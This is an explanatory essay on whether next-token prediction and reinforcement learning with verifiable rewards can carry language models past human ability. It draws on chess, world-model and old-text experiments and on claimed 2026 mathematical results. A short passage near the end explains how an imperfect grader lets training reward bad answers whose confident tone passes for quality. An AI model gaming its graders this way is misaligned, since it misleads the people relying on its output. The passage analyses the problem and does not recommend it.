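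Yudkowsky concluded that the models' training task is harder than "being an actual human". Commenters on the post objected that being human has no upper limit either, since a brain that predicts what its own eyes will see next could always do better. According to one of them, Yudkowsky then narrowed his claim to say that human ability is not enough to do the prediction task perfectly. The narrower claim still answers the ceiling argument well, because it means the loss keeps rewarding improvement past human level. But calculating digits of pi also leaves room for improvement past human level, and the claim does not show how far any particular network will get.

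### What a perfect predictor would write

The average loss has two parts. If people continue a text with token x with probability p(x), and the model gives it probability q(x), the expected loss is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x))

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which the model can't change. The second, the divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only if the two sets are identical.

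A model reaches the minimum expected loss only if it assigns each continuation the same probability that human writers do. Suppose that after "Anna lost her", 50% of writers continue with "keys", 25% with "temper" and 25% with "way". The entropy is 1.5 bits, which is the lowest expected loss possible. A model that assigns 25% to "keys", 50% to "temper" and 25% to "way" has an expected loss of 1.75 bits, so its divergence from the writers' distribution is 0.25 bits. A model that assigns 98% to "keys" and 1% to each of the others correctly favors the most common word, but its expected loss is 3.34 bits.

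Even an ideal predictor, trained on human text, would end up writing as people do. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) discusses one such predictor, Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run exactly. It averages over all possible computer programs, giving more weight to shorter ones. If some program can calculate the true probabilities, the predictor's total loss above the minimum, which Chedid calls excess log loss, stays below a fixed limit however long the text gets, so the excess per token approaches zero.

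Yudkowsky's point still holds, because what people write depends on more than their own abilities. After "8,633 is the product of", a perfect predictor has to find the factors and put nearly all its probability on them. After "The cause of Alzheimer's disease is", it would give each theory a probability that matches how often people name it, even if it could work out which one was true. Perfect prediction therefore requires superhuman ability where a text records something people computed or observed, but only knowledge of people's opinions where it records those opinions.

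To get better answers from a model than the people who wrote its training text could give, someone has to use it differently. For instance, a user could give it the methods section of a planned experiment and have it predict the results, instead of asking for an opinion. A simpler way is to always take the model's most likely answer.

### Better chess than the games it learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess, where ratings make skill easy to measure. They trained transformers with 50 million weights to predict human games from the website Lichess. The models received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500, respectively. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels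 of difficulty.

The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how the software picks from the model's probabilities. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, then rescales the new values to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each move with the probability the model gives it. At 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. Near zero, the software picks the most likely move almost every time.

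With the temperature at 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score roughly 95% in a match between them.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a model sampled at a temperature of 1 can't play better on average than the best player it learned from if every position is equally likely to come from any of the players. The model's probabilities are then the average of the players' own, so the expected quality of its moves is the average of theirs. A low temperature instead works like a vote among the players. In this invented example, a model has learned from three players who each faced the same four positions.

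| Position | Player A | Player B | Player C | Model's probability of the best move | Most likely move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best | Best | Blunder | 2/3 | Best |
| 2 | Best | Blunder | Best | 2/3 | Best |
| 3 | Blunder | Best | Best | 2/3 | Best |
| 4 | Blunder | Blunder | Blunder | 0 | Blunder |

Each of the three players finds the best move in two of the four positions. A model that picks moves in proportion to their probabilities also finds two on average. A model that always plays the most likely move finds three, because in each of the first three positions only one player goes wrong and the other two choose the best move. In position 4 all three players make the same mistake, and so does the model. If one player had found the best move there, picking in proportion to probability would find it a third of the time, but always playing the most likely move would still miss it.

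The experiment fits this account. For the model trained on the weakest players' games, the near-zero temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games varied less than those of the weakest players. They suggested that a 1,000-rated player is like a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 involves more than random slips. If so, 1,500-rated players share some weaknesses, which a vote cannot fix.

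Zhang and colleagues also proved that a low temperature helps when each expert is good at one subject and guesses at random elsewhere. The model then matches the best specialist in every subject, which no single person can do. But it doesn't surpass the specialist in any subject, so it would not be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. The researchers wrote that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

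### Does good prediction require a model of the world?

A model could surpass the people who wrote its training text if learning to predict that text taught it how the world works and it could apply that knowledge to new situations. The best-known evidence that this can happen is the 2022 Othello experiment. The network had never seen a board, but according to Transformer, it used an internal representation of one to play.

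Researchers find such representations by training a simple second model, called a probe, to read the board from the network's vectors. The result depends on how they describe the board, and later studies got different results when they described each square relative to the player whose turn it was. Researchers also can't always tell from a probe which of several readable descriptions the network uses.

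*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models by their outputs rather than their internal representations. It begins with a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000, until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column, so a model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The paper also proves that a model which is always right about what can come next has fully recovered the rules, but the game shows that a model which is nearly always right may have learned almost none of them.

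Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models' next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route. To test whether they had learned the map, the researchers checked whether the models allowed the same choices of where to go next after different routes to the same intersection, and different choices after routes to different intersections. The models did badly on both tests. The map the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

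The models also became much worse at planning routes when they faced detours. How much worse a model gets depends on its training, since Teoh and colleagues' later standard model still completed most of its routes.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that can predict orbits has learned Newton's laws. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths very accurately by treating them as ellipses, but he could not explain them. Newton explained them with a force that also applies to many other problems. The researchers simulated planets with orbits like those of known planets and turned their positions into sequences of 1,000 observations. A transformer trained on these sequences predicted orbits well, even in solar systems absent from its training data.

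They then gave the transformer a small number of examples that stated the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. By Newton's law, the force between bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. A model that already relied on this law should need very few examples to predict the force elsewhere. The transformer instead predicted poor forces. When the researchers used software to search for the formula that best described those predictions, it found a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

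When the same method was applied to Othello, models trained on small new tasks tended to give similar answers for different boards that had the same legal next moves. This makes sense given the models' original training, which rewarded them only for predicting the next move.

These studies are good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee a coherent model of the world. They are weaker evidence about large language models, because each network learned from a single kind of sequence. Kepler predicted orbits without using force, so the transformer could predict them without learning about force. A network that also had to predict tides, pendulums and falling stones would gain more from learning a single law that covers them all. Newton's law is already in a language model's training text, so a harder test is whether the model could find a law that is not in that text.

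### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues call one possible limit the abstraction barrier. A model trained mainly on human writing learns about the world through concepts that people have already formed, such as force and causality. It may be very good at recombining these concepts but unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

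A model trained only on text from before Newton probably couldn't produce general relativity, but no person alive then could have either. Newton published his law of gravitation in 1687, and many people contributed new mathematics, instruments and experiments before Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, from Kepler's elliptical orbits to Newton's law of gravitation. The orbit study gives some reason to doubt that it could, although the transformer in that study was far simpler than a language model and had no way to do experiments.

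The idea of the barrier comes from Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report. He argues that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts, because only an agent that has experiences can connect symbols to physical reality. His argument rests on a philosophical premise about minds, but the empirical claim that models trained on human text do not form new basic concepts could be true for more ordinary reasons. For example, people seldom write down the long process that led them to a concept, so the training text may contain very little of it.

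The two claims also need different evidence. If a language model invented a concept as new as the concept of force once was, the empirical claim would be false. Lerchner's premise could still be defended by saying that the model must have had experiences, which nobody knows how to check. The empirical claim is therefore much more useful for forecasting.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Zahavy about Einstein. No observation had decisively undermined Newtonian physics when Einstein began work on general relativity, so in Zahavy's view he did not reach the theory by compressing data. Einstein imagined an observer in a falling lift, and Zahavy thinks this depended on knowing physically what it is like to move and fall. Zahavy proposes training AI in realistic simulated worlds where it can act, an idea close to LeCun's. This proposal doesn't require the AI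 to be conscious, so someone can accept it and still reject Lerchner's premise.

Genewein and colleagues don't think the barrier would necessarily prevent superintelligence, since large groups of human-level systems might still reach it. But the barrier could slow progress, because a system that forms new concepts has to test them against physical reality.

### Models that have read only old texts

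Demis Hassabis has suggested making the thought experiment more precise by training a model only on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity. Researchers would have to train the model from scratch. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to act as if it knew nothing after a certain date doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, especially knowledge that is only indirectly connected to the question.

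Several groups have trained models on old texts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose training made about 2.6 passes through 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. The paper compares TypewriterLM with other models on two sets of school science questions, which are also called ARC but are unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, and on a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. Guessing gives about 25% on all three tests.

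| Model | Latest text | Weights | Easier science | Harder science | Plausible continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

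TypewriterLM barely does better than guessing on the harder science questions. Even talkie does only slightly better than GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with about an eighth as many weights. If models this weak fail to discover general relativity, we learn almost nothing about whether training on human text limits a model to human ability.

Models trained on old text are weak partly because of the quality of their data. Levine and colleagues found that training on old texts transcribed by conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The tests are also partly unfair because they include questions about things nobody knew in 1930. When the researchers removed these questions, the gap between talkie and an identical model trained on modern web text shrank by about half. They estimate they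 could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

Models trained on old text have shown a small sign of ability beyond their training data. Levine and colleagues showed several of them a few example functions in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked them to write new ones. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The models did far worse than modern ones but improved slowly with scale. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. Given a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, talkie wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers thought this suggested an understanding of inverse functions, but with 100 attempts, a model could also make a one-character change by luck.

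Keeping later knowledge out is difficult too. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details about the United Nations, probably because modern introductions, footnotes or wrongly dated documents got into its data. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their texts. In later training, they limited answers to common function words and words from a historical source passage. They still couldn't rule out leaks, and a single modern footnote about curved spacetime could spoil Hassabis's test.

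In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the weakness of models trained on old text. They used further training to suppress a modern model's knowledge of a famous algorithm, then tested whether the model could reinvent it. The models reinvented just over half of the algorithms, which few programmers could do. Zhao and colleagues treated this success rate as roughly an upper limit, because the models may have retained some of the knowledge. However, this kind of training can also damage related knowledge that the original inventor had, which would make the test too hard.

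Researchers can also test models on discoveries that people made after the models' training data ended. For *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), researchers trained models on data with different shares of facts that appear only once, then checked whether the models could produce the later results exactly. Success depended heavily on that share. There is a statistical reason to expect this. If 200 of 1,000 observations are facts that have come up only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next observation will be a new fact. A good predictor of such data should therefore give some probability to statements it has never seen. Some of these will be false, which is one source of hallucinations, and others will be true discoveries. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a predictor can go beyond the facts in its text, but a model may be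 able to do this without forming any new concepts.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes testing models in artificial worlds with hidden laws, where nobody could have written down the answer. If AI can find simple laws there, or rediscover relativity from old texts, but finds nothing comparable in real physics, the reason may be that the remaining laws of physics are too complex or too hard to test. In mathematics, models have already produced results that no person had found. However, their developers had also trained them with reinforcement learning, so those results do not show what text prediction can do alone.

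## What reinforcement learning adds, and what the results of 2026 show

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model can earn a reward for an answer that no person would have written, as long as the answer passes an automatic check. Developers need problems whose answers software can check, such as equations with known solutions or programming tasks with tests, but they don't need anyone to write out the steps for solving them.

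### One round of training

A round of RLVR has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, picking tokens at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The software subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. Researchers call the difference the advantage.
4. An update to the weights makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely, and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely.

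For G attempts at a problem x, the weights move in the direction

g = (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log p(yᵢₜ | x, earlier tokens of attempt i)

which researchers call the policy gradient. Here yᵢₜ is token t of attempt i, Aᵢ is the attempt's advantage, and ∇ gives the change in the weights that raises the logarithm fastest. Versions in common use also rescale the advantages and limit how far one update can move the model.

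Suppose the problem is 17 × 24. A quarter of the time, the model splits 24 into 20 and 4, and otherwise it guesses the product. In four attempts, it splits once and gets the correct answer, 408, and guesses 398, 418 and 428. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting their average, 0.25, gives advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If the update adds 0.15 to the model's score for splitting and subtracts 0.15 from its score for guessing, the probability of splitting rises from 25% to about 31%. Many such rounds can make splitting almost certain.

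If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. When each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all of them fail 96% of the time with four attempts and 53% of the time with 64. Developers therefore look for problems that the model already solves sometimes.

The formula contains the same log-probabilities as the next-token loss. If people had written the attempts and every advantage were 1, it would be next-token training. But the model writes the attempts itself, and the check determines which ones training reinforces. If 90% of people get a question wrong, a perfect predictor of their answers is also wrong 90% of the time, while a model trained perfectly with RLVR would always be right. The RLVR model is still a "next-token predictor" in the sense that it writes one token at a time, but its training rewards correct answers instead of accurate predictions of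 text.

### Does RLVR create ability?

Because RLVR can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally, it may just make existing abilities more reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and their RLVR-trained versions many attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

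pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01, a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt but about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. In the invented example below, the base model has this 1% chance per attempt on every problem. After training, the other model has a 90% chance per attempt on half of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
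|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 16 | 15% | 50% |
| 64 | 47% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found the same kind of crossover. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

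Lucky guesses explain some of this. The competition's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. But the researchers read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning. They also saw a similar pattern in programming, where blind guesses rarely pass the tests.

A month later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA replied in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and relied too much on mathematics, which the models had already practised. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, including a type of puzzle absent from the training, the trained model solved problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest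 where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, extra attempts helped the trained model no more than the starting model, and sometimes less, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. The starting model had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers, so *ProRL* does not show what RLVR adds to pretraining alone.

A model can gain a new ability by combining old ones. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model made-up functions that rearrange text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in a row. The model could then apply three or more in a row. Neither reinforcement learning on single functions nor training on correct solutions to the same two-function problems had this effect.

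Even pure sharpening can make a large difference on long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about one in a quadrillion. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 99% per step, the chance becomes 61%. A transformer gives every token some probability above zero, so a base model would eventually write any proof if it had unlimited attempts. But attempts are limited in practice, so for judging sufficiency, an increase this large is as good as creating the ability.

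The 2025 experiments used fairly small models and short problems. Outsiders can't repeat them on the strongest models of 2026 because the companies haven't released the base versions. The best evidence from this year is therefore indirect and comes from problems that nobody had solved before.

### Fluids that break down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. The question had been open for roughly 90 years when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presented a proof that it can. The proof concerns a fluid under an outside force. Quanta Magazine explained that such a force could come from gravity or a propeller, and that mathematicians had sometimes used awkward forces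 to make fluids behave oddly. The prize problem requires the force to be smooth.

An internal OpenAI model produced the proof. In his interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Patel said it took 10,000 agents, 130 billion tokens and 88 hours. That is 13 million tokens per agent, or about 41 a second. Patel put the total at 4,000 years of full-time human thinking. Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, said such teams can use more computation without waiting years for a single chain of thought to finish. A team is less efficient than one long chain because no agent has the whole context, and Brown said there isn't yet very good science on teams of this size.

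The human contribution is disputed. Live Science reported in September that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work and, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, has denied all the allegations about the proof's origins.

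Human research on the problem was already far advanced. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described how Alpöge and Buckmaster, with significant help from AI, had extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa to several related equations with a smooth force. The approach builds a flow in rounds. Each round adds a small, rapidly varying ripple, which the slower parts of the flow amplify until it dominates, and then the next round begins.

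In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that their proof follows one of the routes mathematicians expected. They compute an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. AI did much of the work, but people had already worked out the strategy.

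### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function is a formula closely connected to the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. In August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. But Anthropic reported that the model had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy it, up from 41.6%. The proof drew on decades of earlier research.

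On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, made with an internal Claude model and written in 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

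People contributed more than a prompt to this work. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a comparison by Konstantin Kakaes in Quanta Magazine: Alpöge's work with Claude took months of repeated, expert-guided effort, while most of the results OpenAI released in October took a single prompt. Alpöge steered the work towards an analogy with a simpler setting. Claude then did much of the technical work, some of it in areas where Alpöge is not an expert. This account of who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, and Anthropic has an interest in how much credit its model gets.

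The argument appears to rely on existing theory. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of arithmetic geometry and of the modern Langlands programme, a web of connections between number theory and other fields. If that is right, Claude combined more of number theory than any one person had, but did not need a new branch of mathematics. Mathematicians may still find an unfamiliar idea in the 17 million lines.

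### Two faster algorithms

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The standard method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard too.

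In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a paper that refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. People had also defined the problems and recognised why the exponents mattered.

The algorithms have no practical use so far. Leaving aside constant factors, the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1% of the steps with a million numbers. Halving the steps would require an input of around 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The algorithms matter because they show that a widely held belief about computation was wrong, and because experts who had worked on these problems for decades had not found them.

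All three results came from unreleased models whose architecture and training outsiders don't know. The companies' public models are trained first on text prediction and then with reinforcement learning, so these probably were too. If so, the results are evidence for the extended recipe. But they can't show how much of the ability came from RLVR, from pretraining, or from running thousands of agents.

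### Did AI pick the easy problems?

Companies announce successes more readily than failures, and a famous problem can turn out to be easier than its reputation. Litt noted in *The End of Mathematics* (August 2026) that some results AI had reached on its own only completed deep recent work by others. Litt also noticed that different groups kept solving the same problems. Three groups proved Feige's 1/e conjecture at almost the same time, and two of them disclosed that AI had found the proof. Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and after Alpöge posted it, an internal OpenAI model reproduced it. This suggests that certain problems happen to suit today's models, and that a list of solved problems overstates how well the models would do on one picked at random.

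Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis answers this objection. In a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky argued that people had named such a proof over three decades as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody can say it was chosen afterwards because AI had solved it. A week before the proof, forecasters did not expect one until 2035. Yudkowsky concluded that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

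The reply rebuts the charge that AI only solves problems people had neglected or nearly finished. The wider conclusion needs more support, because an exact test is most useful for training when it is also quick and cheap to run. Lean can check a partial argument within a proof in moments, and a team of agents can work on thousands of parts at once. A new drug can also be tested definitively, but a trial takes years and no company can run a million of them.

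### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Models do less well at ordinary professional work. Hong tested them on Epoch AI's own tasks, and Epoch graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses were not mainly gaps in knowledge. A mathematician who uses Lean can largely get around them, because Lean rejects a bad first attempt and it doesn't matter which proof the model prefers, but nothing forces a model to try again when it writes a research report.

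The gap between Astra and Fable is informative because the two models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. If skill at benchmark problems carried over fully to other work, they should have scored about the same here too. The test covers only one organisation's tasks and relies on the judgement of its own staff, and 82% of an employee's standard is not a poor result for a system that works much faster. But the test is fair evidence that a model able to help solve famous problems can be worse than a competent person at work that nobody can score automatically.

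### Is mathematics more than proof?

Toby Ord's doubt that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields comes from the essay *Mathematics Is More Than Proof*. As its title suggests, proving a given statement is only part of a mathematician's job.

The three results fit Ord's view. People had posed the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, and defined what would count as a solution, long before any language model existed. Patel accepts that progress has been strongest in parts of mathematics that involve a lot of checking, such as finding counterexamples. The Navier–Stokes proof constructs a counterexample, a flow that breaks down. The new algorithms are also counterexamples, since each refutes an assumption by doing what was supposed to be impossible. The Riemann proof instead establishes a claim about infinitely many zeros, so the skew towards counterexamples has already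 weakened.

Mathematicians also value a problem for more than its answer. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that settling the Navier–Stokes problem would hardly change weather forecasts or climate models, because engineers already know how well their simulations work. He valued the problem as a source of further advances, and warned that a solution generated mainly by AI could appear in a form that spoils the problem for this purpose.

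There are some signs that explanation lags behind proof. Torres describes an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that OpenAI's Lean proof, though it does prove the theorem, makes a different argument from the written proof published with it. Alpöge released no written proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the versions Claude produced ran to more than 250,000 pages. Software confirmed that the formal proofs are correct, but there was no comparable test of whether a person could learn from the written ones.

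Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the ability to ask powerful questions, so a system can achieve a great deal without that ability. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the missing abilities make AI unimportant, but it does not show that today's models have those abilities. A superintelligence would need them under either definition introduced at the start, because both require it to excel in nearly every field.

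Ord's evidence is also about what models have done so far, which may partly depend on what companies ask them to do. A company that wants attention sets its agents to work on famous conjectures, and has little reason to ask them for a new field that experts might take years to appreciate. Litt has written a story, meant to explore a danger and not as a forecast, in which models take over building theories and posing conjectures from about 2029.

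### The ceiling, and work without a reliable check

If these systems were trained as they appear to have been, the extended recipe is a counterexample to the simplest version of the ceiling claim, that a model which starts from human text can never do better than people. The Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for 167 years. Expert guidance makes it harder to assign credit for the proof, but the companies report that the models also found essential arguments that no person had found. The results are not evidence against a ceiling for pretraining alone, since nobody suggests that a base model produced them.

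They also don't rule out the abstraction barrier that Genewein and colleagues describe, under which a model can combine human concepts but not form new ones. As far as mathematicians have understood them, the new proofs combine existing tools on a scale that people could not manage. This has been enough to solve some of the hardest problems ever posed. Even with such a barrier, models could therefore achieve superhuman results in any field where the necessary concepts already exist.

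Models are harder to train on work that has no reliable check. Developers can have people or another model grade the attempts, but a grader's mistakes matter more as the task gets harder. Suppose a grader accepts every good answer and 5% of bad ones. If half of the attempts are good, about 95% of the accepted answers are good. If only one attempt in 100 is good, about five out of six accepted answers are bad. Training would then reward whatever those bad answers have in common, such as a confident tone that the grader mistakes for quality. A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, so developers can use it on problems where success is extremely rare.

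Hong found that models prefer their own output to better human work, so models used as graders could reward the weaknesses that training should remove. However, models can already judge some work that Lean can't. On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. The draft was written in ordinary mathematical prose, and another expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. If models become reliable judges of such arguments, RLVR could extend to much more of science. It would still be difficult to train models to choose research questions this way, because it can take decades to learn whether a question was good.

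## How much data learning takes, and whether models learn after training

People learn to do many kinds of work that no software can grade, often from a few examples and some advice. A model that could do the same would not need an automatic check or a large dataset for every new skill. Today's models need far more data than people do, and their weights normally stop changing once developers release them.

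### How large the gap is

A learner is sample-efficient if it reaches a given skill with little data. The best-known comparison between people and models comes from Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). Patel assumed that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by the age of 18, which Patel put at roughly 200 million tokens. He compared this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train a frontier model and called the difference "close to a million fold".

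That figure uses the top of the range. If a person encounters 200 million tokens, a million times as many is 200 trillion. Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times as many as a person encounters. The large K2 model trained on about 17 trillion, or roughly 85,000 times as many.

In a second comparison, a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, or 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system. That is more than 300,000 times the teenager's distance for Waymo and 16 million times for Tesla. But a teenager already knows how objects and people move. If all 93,000 or so waking hours of the first 16 years count as practice, the ratios fall to about 70 for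 Waymo and 3,600 for Tesla. Counting Waymo's billions of simulated miles would raise its ratio again.

Patel had better evidence from skills models learn after pretraining. Companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, even for tasks as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language, so a lack of general background can't fully explain why models need so much data.

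Models also learn little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. A pass or fail result carries at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds 1% of the time. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on the longest chains of thought yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. In pretraining, by contrast, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token.

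### Would a larger model need less data?

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain may be larger than any language model. Patel compared the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells) with the roughly 5 trillion weights in a frontier model. If a synapse does about as much as a weight, a model the size of a brain might learn from as little data as a person does.

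The scaling formula from 2022 allows a rough test. For Chinchilla, the terms for limited size and limited data are 0.0835 and 0.1632. An infinitely large model has no size term, so it matches Chinchilla's loss when

410.7/D^0.28 = 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 0.2467

This gives about 320 billion tokens, compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion, so infinite size cuts the data by a factor of only about four.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the constants in the Chinchilla scaling law. The team reconstructed the results of 245 training runs from a published chart and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding the exponents had made the fit even worse. With the corrected values (A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658), Chinchilla's model-size and data terms become 0.0815 and 0.0752. An infinitely large model would then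 need about 190 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, about one-seventh as many as Chinchilla used.

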